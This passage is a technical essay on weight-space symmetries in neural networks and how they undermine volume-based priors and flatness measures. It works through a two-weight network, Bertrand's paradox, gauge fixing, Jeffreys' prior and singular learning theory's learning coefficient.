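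Transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain a similar symmetry. An attention head computes how strongly each position in a text should draw on every other position. It multiplies the vector at one position by a query matrix W_Q and the vector at another by a key matrix W_K, then compares the results. The comparison depends only on the product W_Q W_K^T, where T is the transpose. Replacing W_Q with W_Q G and W_K with W_K (G^-1)^T, for any invertible matrix G, leaves this product unchanged. Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Symmetries and Singularities* that if each matrix has d rows, k columns and full rank, k² of the 2dk directions in weight space have no effect. For d = 768 and k = 64, that is 4,096 out of 98,304.

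Most classifiers end with a softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Scores of 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and so do scores of 6 and 5. Adding the same vector to every row of the last weight matrix shifts all the scores for a given input equally, so the probabilities don't change. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) examines this symmetry.

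### A network with two weights

The network f(x) = abx has two weights, but its behaviour depends only on their product, B = ab. The configurations (a, b) = (1, 1), (2, 1/2) and (-10, -1/10) all have B = 1. For any nonzero B, the configurations with that product form a hyperbola with two branches, one where a is positive and one where a is negative.

Let s = ln|a| be the position along a branch. On the positive branch, a = e^s and b = Be^-s. To express a small area da db in terms of B and s, we need the Jacobian determinant, the factor by which areas change between the two sets of coordinates:

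|∂a/∂B × ∂b/∂s - ∂a/∂s × ∂b/∂B| = |0 - e^s e^-s| = 1

So da db = dB ds, and the negative branch gives the same result. For every nonzero B, s runs from minus infinity to infinity, so the orbit has the same infinite length under the flat measure da db.

Allowing a small error in B does not help. The configurations with a positive and ab between 0.9 and 1.1 form a strip around the hyperbola. Between a = 1 and a = 2, the strip's area is 0.2 ln 2, or about 0.139. Between a = 2 and a = 4, the strip is twice as long and half as thick, so its area is again 0.139. Each doubling of a adds the same area, so the total is infinite.

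A probability distribution over the weights makes the total finite by giving little or no weight to the far ends of each orbit. If q(a, b) is the density of the weights, the density of B is the integral of q over s along both branches. For weights drawn uniformly from [-2, 2], q is 1/16 inside the square and zero outside. The orbit of B is inside the square when s is between ln(|B|/2) and ln 2, a length of ln(4/|B|), so

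p(B) = 2 × ln(4/|B|)/16 = ln(4/|B|)/8

For weights drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the integral is K_0(|B|)/π, where K_0 is a modified Bessel function. If we instead cut off every orbit at the same two values of s, each B has the same density.

| Cutoff | Density at B = 0.1 | Density at B = 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian weights | 0.773 | 0.134 | 5.8 |
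| Uniform weights on [-2, 2] | 0.461 | 0.173 | 2.7 |
| Equal finite ranges of s | same for both | same for both | 1 |

These differences can change a conclusion. Suppose the data are four times as probable if B is 1 as if B is 0.1. With Gaussian weights, the posterior density is still higher at 0.1, by 5.8 to 4. With uniform weights, it is higher at 1, by 4 to 2.7. Both calculations compare the same two functions, y = 0.1x and y = x, which give no reason to prefer either calculation.

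Gaussian weights favour small products because a Gaussian gives higher density to configurations with a smaller a² + b². Kobialka and colleagues show that, for a given product B, this sum is smallest when |a| = |b| = √|B|. On the orbit of B = 1, the density at (10, 0.1) is about e^49 times smaller than at (1, 1). The orbit of B = 0.1 passes closer to the origin, so a longer stretch of it has appreciable density.

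Widening the range of the weights reduces the dependence, but very slowly. With uniform weights on [-L, L], the ratio is 1 + 1/(2 log_10 L), which approaches 1 as L grows but is still 1.25 at L = 100 and reaches 1.01 only at L = 10^50.

A network stored on a computer has only finitely many configurations, because each weight has limited precision. Counting them doesn't give a neutral answer either, because the result depends on the convention for storing numbers. The usual floating-point format has as many stored numbers between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4, so they are spread roughly evenly in ln|a| rather than in a. The density of stored configurations is then roughly proportional to 1/|ab|, so configurations with products near 0.1 are about ten times as dense as those with products near 1.

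Kobialka and colleagues suggest the same density, 1/|ab|, to match the rescaling symmetry, and they point out that its total is infinite. But the symmetry does not determine which density to use. In this network, rescaling a and b in opposite directions also leaves the flat measure unchanged, along with any measure of the form g(B) dB ds, and we could choose g to produce any ratio we like.

### Bertrand's paradox

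In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. If the circle has radius 1, the chord is longer when the distance r from its midpoint to the centre is less than 1/2. Bertrand gave three ways of choosing the chord, each of which spreads something evenly:

| What is spread evenly | Density of r | Probability of a longer chord |
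|---|---|---|
| Midpoints along a radius | 1 | 1/2 |
| Midpoints over the disc | 2r | 1/4 |
| Endpoints around the circle | 2/(π√(1 - r²)) | 1/3 |

The three densities differ by a Jacobian. If u is another coordinate for the same chords, then

p(r) = p(u) |du/dr|

When midpoints are spread evenly over the disc, the fraction of the disc's area that lies closer to the centre than a midpoint at radius r is u = r², which is uniform between 0 and 1. Since du/dr = 2r, a uniform density in u becomes a density of 2r in r. The same rule, with a determinant in place of the derivative, gave da db = dB ds.

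Jaynes argued in 1973 that Bertrand's problem has a definite answer because it does not specify the circle's size or position. If someone throws straws onto the floor from far away, the probability should not depend on the circle's exact position or size, and only 1/2 meets this requirement. In 2015 Alon Drory replied that the same kind of argument gives Bertrand's other answers when the chords are produced differently. For example, if someone throws a dart to choose the midpoint, the answer is 1/4. So the symmetries give an answer only once we specify how to produce the chord.

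For a network, the corresponding process is the random choice of starting weights. If we draw a and b from standard Gaussians, the ratio of 5.8 is correct for untrained networks, and it stays correct in other coordinates if we transform the density too. But whether a density is uniform depends on the coordinates, and so does any volume computed without a stated measure. A smooth change of coordinates does preserve the exponent with which a volume shrinks as the allowed excess loss goes to zero. Physicists could use Liouville's theorem to justify uniformity in positions and momenta, but gradient descent doesn't preserve volume in the weights, so it gives no similar justification for uniformity there.

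### Compact and non-compact groups

Not every continuous symmetry gives an infinite orbit. Compare the network f(x) = (a² + b²)x. The configurations with the same positive B now form a circle of radius √B, and rotating the point (a, b) leaves the behaviour unchanged. With θ for the angle,

da db = ½ dB dθ

Since θ runs only from 0 to 2π, the orbits need no cutoff, and the flat measure gives every positive B a finite density of π. We still have to choose a measure, because Gaussian weights would favour small values of B here too.

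Rotations form a compact group, which for a group of matrices means that the entries are bounded and the group contains all its limits. *Stochastic Neural Network Symmetrisation in Markov Categories* (2024) explains that compactness matters because every compact group has a Haar measure with a finite total, which acts as a uniform distribution over the group. If we draw a rotation from this distribution and apply any fixed rotation to it, the result has the same distribution. Finite groups are also compact, and for the M! reorderings of M neurons, the Haar measure gives each a probability of 1/M!.

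Rescalings have no uniform distribution. Such a distribution over the factor c would have to give the same probability to the intervals from 1 to 2, from 2 to 4, from 4 to 8 and so on, because doubling c turns each interval into the next. There are infinitely many of these intervals, so their probabilities cannot add up to one. The measure that multiplication leaves unchanged is dc/c, and its total is infinite. *The Marginalization Paradox and the Formal Bayes' Law* (Wallstrom, 2007) gives translations and invertible matrices as further examples of non-compact groups. The symmetries of ReLU neurons (rescalings), softmax outputs (translations) and attention heads (invertible matrices) are therefore all non-compact.

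This limits some methods that average over symmetries. Gelberg and colleagues could average an approximate posterior over all reorderings of the neurons, but no uniform average exists over all rescalings. *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers* (2026) instead averages over a finite set of transformations, and warns that guarantees for compact groups do not automatically apply.

Statisticians often work with improper priors, whose total is infinite, such as one that gives equal weight to every possible value of an unknown mean. In that example, one measurement is enough to make the posterior's total finite, because values far from the measurement have a very low likelihood. But every configuration on a network's orbit has the same likelihood, so the posterior's total along the orbit stays infinite however much data there is.

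According to Wallstrom, Jaynes and his critics agreed that an improper prior has meaning only as a limit of proper ones. For the product network, that limit depends on the sequence of proper priors. The ratio tends to 1 if the weights are uniform on ever larger intervals, and to 10 if ln|a| and ln|b| are.

Even a single sequence of priors can have two limits. Wallstrom takes an example from the statistician Mervyn Stone, in which x is a measurement of an unknown mean θ with a normal error of variance 1. The improper prior is proportional to exp(θ), and normal priors with mean n and variance n approximate it as n grows. For any fixed x, the posterior tends to a normal distribution centred on x + 1. But under the nth prior, x is likely to be near n, and for such measurements the posterior is centred close to x. Wallstrom argues that only the second kind of limit is sound. This limit exists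 for translations and rescalings, but apparently not for the group of invertible matrices.

### Making a minimum sharp without changing the function

These infinities undermined a popular explanation of why trained networks do well on new data. According to this explanation, SGD tends to find flat minima, where the loss stays low over a wide region of configurations, and flat minima generalise better than sharp ones. One way to measure flatness is the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss is less than a small amount ε above its value at the minimum. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) proved that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, this volume is infinite for every minimum where neither layer's weights are all zero.

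Their proof starts with a small box around the minimum, inside the low-loss region. Multiplying the n_1 weights of the first layer by α and dividing the n_2 weights of the second layer by α multiplies the volume of the box by α^(n_1 - n_2), but each rescaled point has the same loss as the original. With 100 weights in the first layer and one in the second, α = 2 multiplies the volume by 2^99, about 6 × 10^29. If n_1 and n_2 differ, we can therefore make the volume as large as we like. If they are equal, we can choose α so that repeated rescaling produces infinitely many non-overlapping boxes of equal volume, like the successive pieces of the strip around ab = 1.

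Another measure of flatness is the curvature of the loss, given by its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Suppose the network f(x) = abx has to learn y = x, with loss (ab - 1)². At any minimum, the largest curvature in any direction is 2(a² + b²).

| Configuration | Function | Largest curvature |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | y = x | 4 |
| (10, 0.1) | y = x | about 200 |
| (100, 0.01) | y = x | about 20,000 |

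Dinh and colleagues proved for ReLU networks in general that any minimum with a nonzero Hessian has an equivalent minimum that is as sharp as we like. A third measure, the highest loss within a fixed distance of the minimum, fails too. We can shrink the first layer's weights until the point where they are all zero lies within that distance, and at that point the network outputs zero for every input.

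Rescaling cannot bring the curvature in the two-weight example below 4, but a change of coordinates can make any minimum flatter. Weight normalisation, a common technique, writes a weight vector as a length multiplied by the unit vector v/‖v‖. Doubling v leaves the output unchanged but divides the curvature with respect to v by four. Dinh and colleagues concluded that we can infer nothing about generalisation from flatness unless we specify the parametrisation.

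### Flatness after 2017

The 2017 result didn't rule out a correlation between flatness and generalisation in the networks that training actually produces. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) cites a large 2019 comparison of more than 40 measures, in which those of sharpness best predicted generalisation. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for flat regions, has improved results across many architectures and datasets, according to *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026).

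Perhaps ordinary training rarely produces badly unbalanced weights. Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*, rescaled networks partway through training and found that flatness soon returned to a typical value as training continued. But flatness correlated much more weakly with generalisation under some variants of SGD, including the widely used Adam.

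Researchers also tried to build flatness measures that rescaling would not affect. Several multiply the curvature in each layer by the square of the layer's weights, which cancels the effect of rescaling whole layers. Zhang and colleagues point out that these measures still change if we rescale individual neurons by different factors. They instead recommend the induced prior P(f), which does not change under any rescaling and predicted generalisation more reliably in their experiments. That advantage depends on first choosing a distribution over the weights.

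The problem extends beyond flatness to the Laplace approximation, which estimates the evidence P(D) by fitting a Gaussian to the posterior around one trained configuration, using the curvature there. Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, rescaled a trained image classifier in 20 ways that left its outputs unchanged. The log of the estimated evidence varied by 34,700, and the approximation's predicted probabilities differed by up to 0.26.

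Pal and Rai then compared networks with hidden layers of 64 and 128 neurons. The method ranked the narrower network higher when the two were similarly rescaled. When they rescaled the narrower one much more strongly, the method ranked the wider one higher in all 400 comparisons, although neither network's outputs had changed. An exact calculation with a fixed prior would avoid this, because it integrates over every configuration. In three large image classifiers, however, the trained weights were already well balanced, and removing the dependence on scale did not improve the predictions.

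Several groups had found only a weak correlation between flatness and generalisation in transformers. In *Hide & Seek*, da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) attribute this to the symmetries of attention, which older sharpness measures do not account for. They redefine sharpness on the quotient space, where each orbit is a single point.

*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) uses the same idea to prove a link between SGD and flatness. Suppose a network fits its training data exactly and small random disturbances do not grow, on average, from one step of SGD to the next. Then the flatness measure, which is lower for flatter minima, is at most twice the batch size divided by the step size. In a small ReLU network with 10 hidden neurons, all 11 stable combinations of batch size and step size satisfied this bound. Under further assumptions about the data, a low value of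 the measure also limits the error on new inputs. But curvature in the quotient space depends on how we measure distances between orbits. The symmetries alone do not determine this, and Miyagawa's theorems take it as given.

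## Can a choice of measure repair the count?

The flat measure gives every nonzero slope B of the network f(x) = abx the same infinite length of configurations. There are several ways to get a finite comparison. We can use the distribution of the starting weights, keep one configuration from each orbit, count only functions that data can tell apart, or count the numbers that a computer can store. The results disagree about how much denser B = 0.1 is than B = 1:

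| What we count | Density at B = 0.1 divided by density at B = 1 |
|---|---|
| Gaussian starting weights, standard deviation 1 | 5.8 |
| Gaussian starting weights, standard deviation 0.5 | 100 |
| One configuration per orbit, flat measure | 1 |
| One configuration per orbit, scale-invariant measure | 10 |
| Functions that data can tell apart | 1 |
| Pairs of 32-bit floating-point numbers | 9.9 |

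### The distribution of the starting weights

The simplest measure to choose is the distribution from which a programmer draws the weights before training. Its total probability is 1, and it needs no philosophical defence because it is already part of the procedure.

But the result depends on the programmer's settings. If a and b are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviations σ_a and σ_b, the density of B is

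p(B) = K_0(|B|/σ_aσ_b) / (πσ_aσ_b)

Halving both standard deviations from 1 raises the ratio from 5.8 to 100, and doubling them lowers it to 2.5. The ratio also depends on the network's width. A network with M hidden units computes f(x) = (a_1b_1 + ... + a_Mb_M)x, which gives the same straight lines as before. With standard Gaussian weights, the ratio is 2.5 for two units and 1.07 for ten. None of these ratios is evidence about which line generated the data.

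Kobialka and colleagues nevertheless recommend Gaussian priors with the same spread for every weight, and they work out what such priors do to the posterior. These priors respect reorderings and sign flips of the hidden units, but not rescalings. For a ReLU network without biases, they prove a result about adjacent layers with d_1 and d_2 weights. If every weight has prior variance τ², the posterior averages of the layers' summed squared weights differ by exactly

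τ²(d_1 - d_2)

The prior averages differ by the same amount, so data can make the weights larger or smaller overall but cannot change this difference between the layers. In f(x) = abx, each layer has one weight, so a² and b² have the same posterior average however much data we collect.

When several hidden neurons in an oversized network do the job of one, the prior also determines how they divide the work. Kobialka and colleagues find that, near the configurations with the smallest weights, the neurons' shares follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for fractions that add up to one. With two neurons and one input, every division is equally probable. If there are 100 inputs instead, each neuron's share is usually between 0.45 and 0.55.

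Individual weights in such a network can look as if the data had not affected them. If the linear network with M units must have slope β, the covariance between a unit's two weights is only β/M, and each weight's variance is close to its prior value. Kobialka and colleagues call this "prior conformity". In up to 10 million posterior samples from 10,000 chains, they found that weights in the middle layers closely resembled their Gaussian prior. The samples still contained intricate correlations between weights, so the data had influenced the networks. The data constrain combinations of weights, and the prior determines how the weights are distributed along directions that leave the function unchanged.

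### One configuration from each orbit

Physicists face a similar redundancy in electromagnetism, where infinitely many descriptions, related by "gauge" transformations, represent the same field. They handle it by gauge fixing, which keeps one description from each orbit, or set of equivalent descriptions, but the orbits must still have the right relative weights. *Feynman diagrams for pedestrians and mathematicians* illustrates this with functions on a plane that depend only on the distance r from the origin. We can keep one point from each circle around the origin, but we have to weight it by r, because a circle's circumference is proportional to r. Without that factor, we would conclude that half of a disc lies within half its radius, when only a quarter does.

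The weighting factor is a Jacobian, which physicists call the Faddeev-Popov determinant. *Gauge Symmetries, Symmetry Breaking, and Gauge-Invariant Approaches* (2021) explains that this determinant lets us split an integral over all configurations into one over the chosen representatives and one along the orbits.

We can test this on f(x) = abx, where a and b are positive and B = ab. We can represent each value of B by the balanced configuration a = b = √B, or by a = 1, b = B. If we measure only length along each line of representatives, the two choices give different densities. A small change dB moves the balanced representative by dB/√(2B), which makes B = 0.1 about 3.2 times as dense as B = 1. The same change moves the other representative by dB, which makes both values of B equally dense.

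The Jacobian removes the disagreement. A small step ds along the orbit changes (a, b) by (a ds, -b ds). At the balanced configuration, this step has length √(2B) ds and is perpendicular to the line of representatives, so the area is

dB/√(2B) × √(2B) ds = dB ds

On the line a = 1, the steps (0, dB) and (ds, -B ds) span a parallelogram whose area is also dB ds. The integral over s is an infinite factor, but it is the same for every orbit, so we can drop it. The ratio is then 1 for both choices.

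This works in the two-weight network because rescaling leaves the flat measure unchanged, but it generally fails for larger neurons. Take a ReLU neuron with n incoming weights w, no bias and one positive outgoing weight a. Multiplying w by c and dividing a by c multiplies volumes by c^(n-1). The neuron's function depends only on the vector v = aw. If we choose the representative with a = 1, the density is uniform in v. If we choose the balanced one, where a equals the length of w, the density is proportional to ‖v‖^(-(n-1)/2), even after we include the Jacobian. With three incoming weights, the balanced choice makes the density at length 0.1 ten times the density at length 1. To keep the result from depending on the choice of representative, we have to start from a measure that rescaling leaves unchanged.

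*Identifiability of Latent Space Network Models on Anisotropic Thurston Geometries* (2026) meets this requirement in a statistical model that places the nodes of a graph in a curved space. Moving all the nodes together changes nothing observable, and the group of such moves is non-compact, so the posterior's total mass is infinite. Because these moves leave both the prior and the likelihood unchanged, it is legitimate to keep one representative of each orbit and include a Jacobian factor.

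For neural networks, the obvious candidate is the scale-invariant density 1/|ab|. In the coordinates B and s it becomes

da db/|ab| = dB ds/|B|

and its total is infinite for two separate reasons. The integral over s is infinite, as before. The integral over B is infinite too, because each factor of ten in B, such as 0.01 to 0.1 or 0.1 to 1, receives the same weight, and there are infinitely many of them in both directions.

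Keeping one configuration per orbit removes only the first infinity. Data can rule out large slopes but not slopes very close to zero, because with noisy data their likelihood is almost the same as that of B = 0, so the posterior's total mass near zero stays infinite. If we cut out a small interval around zero and then shrink it, all the posterior probability eventually moves to B = 0, even if the data strongly favour B = 1.

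Both dB ds and dB ds/|B| are invariant under rescaling, and gauge fixing gives no reason to prefer either. Physicists do not have this problem because their theory specifies the measure before they choose representatives, so which representatives they choose does not affect any observable quantity.

In machine learning, the choice can also affect training. Terin (2026), in *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks*, added a penalty on the squared difference between the logarithms of the lengths of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weight vectors. In a ReLU network with 20 hidden neurons, a moderate penalty kept training stable at a step size where ordinary gradient descent became unstable, but a strong penalty raised the average validation error from 0.52 to 0.63. Favouring a particular representative during training can change which function the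 network learns, even though rescaling a finished network leaves its function unchanged.

### A Gaussian prior on the representative

Pal and Rai combine a Gaussian prior with a choice of representative so that the Laplace approximation doesn't depend on how a trained network is scaled. In the usual version, empirical Bayes, the prior's variance is the value that maximises the estimated evidence. They show that this value depends on the position along the orbit, using a two-weight ReLU network that computes f(x) = abx for positive inputs. With plenty of data, the selected variance is close to a² + b², so it is about 2 for the configuration (1, 1) and about 100 for (10, 0.1), although both compute y = x.

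Their remedy is to rescale every hidden neuron, before fitting the approximation, until

(size of incoming weights)^(1-γ) = (size of outgoing weights)^γ

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0, the incoming weights have size 1. If γ is 1, the outgoing weights do, and if γ is 1/2, the two sizes are equal. The Gaussian prior then applies to the rescaled network. In the original coordinates, this amounts to a prior whose spread changes along with the scale of the weights.

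In the test with 20 rescaled copies of one image classifier, this reduced the range of the log evidence from 34,700 to less than 0.02. It can also improve predictions. For a convolutional classifier that was right 77% of the time, rescaling first raised the average confidence from 53% under the standard approximation to 64%.

The resulting prior still depends on γ. For f(x) = abx with a prior variance of 1, the Gaussian factor at the representative is exp(-(1 + B²)/2) if γ is 0 and exp(-|B|) if γ is 1/2. The first is 1.6 times as large at B = 0.1 as at B = 1, and the second is 2.5 times as large. On the image classifier, the log evidence was about 12,400 higher with γ = 0.25 than with γ = 1. Pal and Rai choose γ by maximising the evidence, which is a reasonable way to tune a prediction method. But a prior chosen this way depends on the training data, so it can't represent our beliefs before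 seeing them.

The method also requires an exact rescaling symmetry, which normalisation layers inside a network break. *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) instead tunes the strength of the prior on groups of layers. In a network with 11 million weights, a standard prior was too weak to stop the approximation from diverging along the scale directions, while a much stronger one made the posterior too narrow.

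### Functions that data can tell apart

All these measures start with configurations, but Jeffreys' prior starts with the probability distributions that a model can represent. The physicist Vijay Balasubramanian interpreted this prior as a count in *Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics*.

Suppose someone draws N observations from one of two distributions, p or q, and we have to guess which. If we fix the probability of mistaking p for q, the smallest achievable probability of the opposite mistake falls roughly as exp(-N D), where D is the relative entropy of p with respect to q. Two distributions are therefore hard to tell apart if D is less than about κ/N, where κ is a constant that depends on the error rates we allow. For parameters that differ by a small amount Δ,

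D ≈ ½ Σ J_ij Δ_i Δ_j

where J is the Fisher information matrix. The parameter values that we cannot distinguish from a given one fill an ellipsoid, and its volume is proportional to 1/√(det J). Balasubramanian covers the parameter space with such ellipsoids and gives each of them equal weight. As N grows, the density of ellipsoids approaches Jeffreys' prior,

w(θ) ∝ √(det J(θ))

For a coin with probability p of heads, J is 1/(p(1 - p)). There are about four times as many distinguishable coins between p = 0.01 and p = 0.02 as between p = 0.50 and p = 0.51, although a uniform prior on p gives the two intervals equal weight. The count is the same whether we describe the coin by p, by p² or by the odds, so Jeffreys' prior avoids the dependence on coordinates that defeats the principle of indifference.

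Now suppose that the outputs of f(x) = abx have Gaussian noise of variance 1 and that x² averages 1. In terms of the slope, J = 1 for every B. With 200 observations and κ = 1, we cannot distinguish slopes that differ by less than 0.1, so each interval has length 0.2 and five of them fit between 0 and 1. They are equally dense near 0.1 and near 1. In terms of the weights, however, the Fisher matrix is

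J = [ b² ab ; ab a² ], with det J = a²b² - a²b² = 0

The determinant is zero at every configuration, because a step along the orbit has no effect that we could detect in data. Jeffreys' prior on the weights is therefore zero everywhere, and we can't normalise it. To use it, we have to replace the two weights with the single parameter B, which removes the orbit.

LaMont and Wiggins adopt this as a principle. Taking the Gibbs paradox as their model, they propose a "generalized principle of indifference", under which each set of indistinguishable models together receives the weight of one distinguishable model. They estimate the number of models consistent with N observations from the counterpart of the physical entropy, and choose the prior so that this number is about one for every parameter value. In a model with K parameters, none of them redundant, the result for large N is

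w(θ) ≈ (N/2π)^(K/2) √(det J(θ)) exp(-K)

This is Jeffreys' prior with a particular scale, and the scale matters when we compare models of different sizes. Near the best fit, the likelihood is concentrated in a volume of about (2π/N)^(K/2)/√(det J), so the evidence is roughly the highest likelihood times exp(-K), a penalty of a factor of e for each useful parameter. For f(x) = abx, K = 1, so the second weight adds no penalty.

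LaMont and Wiggins tested the principle on data from five simple models. With flat priors over unlimited ranges, the only model without free parameters had the highest posterior probability whichever model had generated the data, because an infinite range makes the evidence for every other model zero. With their prior, the model that had generated the data had the highest posterior probability.

This success undermines the degeneracy argument. A behaviour is supposed to deserve a higher prior if more configurations produce it, but here the extra configurations have no effect on its weight. In the earlier example of a single unit with 27 configurations, 12 produce constant 0 and four produce constant 1, but a count of distinguishable functions gives both the same weight as a function that only one configuration produces. This is much more drastic than dividing by N! in a gas, which leaves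 the relative probabilities of macrostates unchanged when the number of molecules is fixed.

Jeffreys' prior also has trouble with parameters that are almost redundant. Suppose we add a tiny term to the network, so that f(x) = abx + εax². Rescaling now changes the function slightly, and √(det J) is proportional to ε|a|. When we normalise the prior, ε cancels, however small it is. If both weights lie between -2 and 2, the density at B = 0.1 is 1.3 times the density at B = 1. So a difference between configurations changes the prior over slopes even when it is too small for any realistic experiment to detect.

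Abbott and Machta (2022) conclude in *Far from Asymptopia* that Jeffreys' prior introduces "enormous bias" in typical scientific models, which have many parameters but far fewer relevant directions. In an example from *Information geometry for multiparameter models* (2021), the prior works well with three parameters, but with 26 it centres the posterior 20 standard deviations away from the data. Abbott and Machta prefer a prior that depends on how much data someone plans to collect. It approaches Jeffreys' prior only when the amount of data is exponential in the number of parameters, which is unattainable for any large neural network.

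### Numbers that a computer can store

Counting the configurations that a computer can store favours small products, because floating-point numbers are spread almost evenly in ln|a| and ln|b|. The common 32-bit format has 2^23 (about 8.4 million) numbers in each doubling, such as from 1 to 2. It covers 254 doublings, leaving aside a few special values.

The count therefore amounts to the scale-invariant measure with cutoffs. The cutoffs reduce the ratio from 10 to about 9.9, because slightly fewer pairs of stored numbers have a product between 0.1 and 0.2 than between 1 and 2.

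Engineers chose this spacing to keep rounding errors small relative to the stored numbers, not to represent expectations about neural networks. About 85% of all stored pairs have a product smaller than 10^-6 or larger than 10^6 in absolute value. With a fine, evenly spaced grid between -2 and 2, the ratio would be close to 2.7, the value for uniform weights. Switching the storage format would thus change our prior over straight lines by a factor of more than three.

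Rounding also makes it hard to decide which configurations share a behaviour in a literal count. Doubling a and halving b is exact in floating-point arithmetic unless a number leaves the permitted range. Multiplying a by 3 and dividing b by 3 usually is not, because the computer has to round. Terin applied 200 random rescalings to a trained network and found average changes in the output of around 10^-17. If we required identical outputs, we would count these configurations as different behaviours. To group them together we need a tolerance, and then we are measuring a volume again, which the count was supposed to replace.

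### Symmetries and ignorance

In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes (1968) described the measure m(x) as proportional to the limiting density of discrete points. Floating-point numbers have such a density, but Jaynes wanted the measure to represent complete ignorance. He proposed finding it by requiring, for consistency, that two problems with the same prior information have the same prior probabilities.

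One of his examples is the rate at which random events occur. Two observers have clocks that run at different speeds, so one observer's rate λ is the other's rate qλ. If neither knows anything about the timescale, they should use the same function f as their prior. Changing from one clock to the other then requires

f(λ) = q f(qλ)

for every positive q, and the only solution is a density proportional to 1/λ. Jaynes contrasts this indifference between problems with the older indifference between events, which relies on intuition about which events are equally probable.

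The same reasoning applies to the slope B. If we know nothing about the units of the output, multiplying B by any constant should make no difference, so the density must be proportional to 1/|B| and the ratio is 10. But if adding a known line, kx, to all the outputs would leave us equally ignorant, then adding k to B should make no difference, so the density must be uniform and the ratio is 1. No density satisfies both requirements, so the method works only after we have decided which changes leave us equally ignorant.

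The symmetry between weights does not settle the choice of measure. Rescaling a and b in opposite directions leaves the function unchanged, so the symmetry can determine how to spread probability along an orbit, but not how to divide it between orbits. Jaynes recognised that symmetries determine a prior only in part when they have fewer adjustable numbers than the problem has parameters. In f(x) = abx there is one rescaling for two weights, which leaves a measure of the form g(B) dB ds with g undetermined. Terin's network has 61 weights and biases but only 20 independent rescalings, so the undetermined function has 41 variables.

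Even a full set of symmetries may not determine a unique measure, as Drory argued about Bertrand's chords in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (2015).

Jaynes also accepted that priors of complete ignorance usually have an infinite total. He treated them as a starting measure rather than as realistic states of knowledge, since nobody is equally ignorant about the scale of an atom and the scale of a galaxy. We then add real information by maximising entropy relative to that measure. For the two weights, suppose we know only the average of a² + b². Relative to the flat measure, maximising entropy gives independent Gaussians with equal variances, and if the average is 2, the ratio is again 5.8. Relative to 1/|ab|, the problem has no solution, because the total stays infinite near a = 0 and b = 0. To choose between these measures, or to choose g(B) directly, we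 need to know which slopes are plausible for the task, which we can't learn from the symmetries of the weights.

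## What does the growth rate of the volume settle?

The measures in the last section assign different volumes to the same slope of f(x) = abx. But for any nonzero slope, the volume shrinks at the same rate under each measure as we demand a closer match. This rate is the central quantity in singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators have developed over the past two decades. The theory describes Bayesian learning in models where different parameters can give the same probability distribution. We can use the rate to compare some solutions regardless of which smooth measure we choose, but we can't use it to decide whether a slope of 0.1 deserves more weight than a slope of 1.

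Many textbook theorems about large samples assume a "regular" model. In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet, a mathematician, says a model is regular if different parameters give different distributions and any tiny step in the parameters changes the distribution at a nonzero rate. A model that breaks either condition is singular. The network f(x) = abx breaks both, since moving along an orbit changes a and b but not the distribution.

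### Volume near the best loss

Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters whose loss is within ε of the lowest possible. The loss here is an average over all the data that the source could produce, not only the training examples. If the loss is analytic, meaning that a Taylor series describes it near every point, and the parameters have a bounded range, then for small ε

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (-ln ε)^(m-1)

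The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, a positive rational number. The multiplicity m is a whole number, usually 1, and c is a constant. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) traces this law to Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem on the resolution of singularities. The theorem gives new coordinates in which even a complicated loss is locally a product of powers, so we can calculate the volume directly.

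A single parameter w between -1 and 1 is enough to illustrate λ. If the loss is w², it is at most ε when |w| is at most ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. For a loss of w⁴, the bound on |w| is ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4.

| Allowed loss ε | Share of the range with w² ≤ ε | Share with w⁴ ≤ ε | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 10^-8 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 |

No constant factor can offset a difference in λ once ε is small enough. If we multiplied every volume in the w² column by 100, w⁴ would still have more volume once ε fell below 10^-8.

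The network f(x) = abx shows what m does. Suppose it has to learn the slope B, with loss (ab - B)² and weights drawn uniformly from [-2, 2]. Integrating the density of slopes, ln(4/|B|)/8, gives these volumes for small ε:

| Slope to learn | V(ε) | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 √ε | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 √ε | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0 | (1 + ln(4/√ε)) √ε/4 | 1/2 | 2 |

A slope of zero has 5 times the volume of a slope of 1 at ε = 10^-4 and 12 times at ε = 10^-12, and the ratio keeps growing as ε shrinks. It grows because the lines a = 0 and b = 0, which both give slope zero, cross. But slopes of 0.1 and 1 have the same λ and the same m, so the ratio of 2.7 between their volumes is a ratio of constants, as were the 5.8, the 10 and the other values in the last section.

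### Why the exponent survives a change of measure

Suppose we replace the flat measure with one that has a smooth, positive density. Near the best parameters, this density lies between two positive numbers, say 0.5 and 3, so the new volume is between 0.5 and 3 times the old one for every small ε. That can change c, but a factor that stays between fixed limits can't turn ε^(1/2) into ε^(1/4) or add a logarithm.

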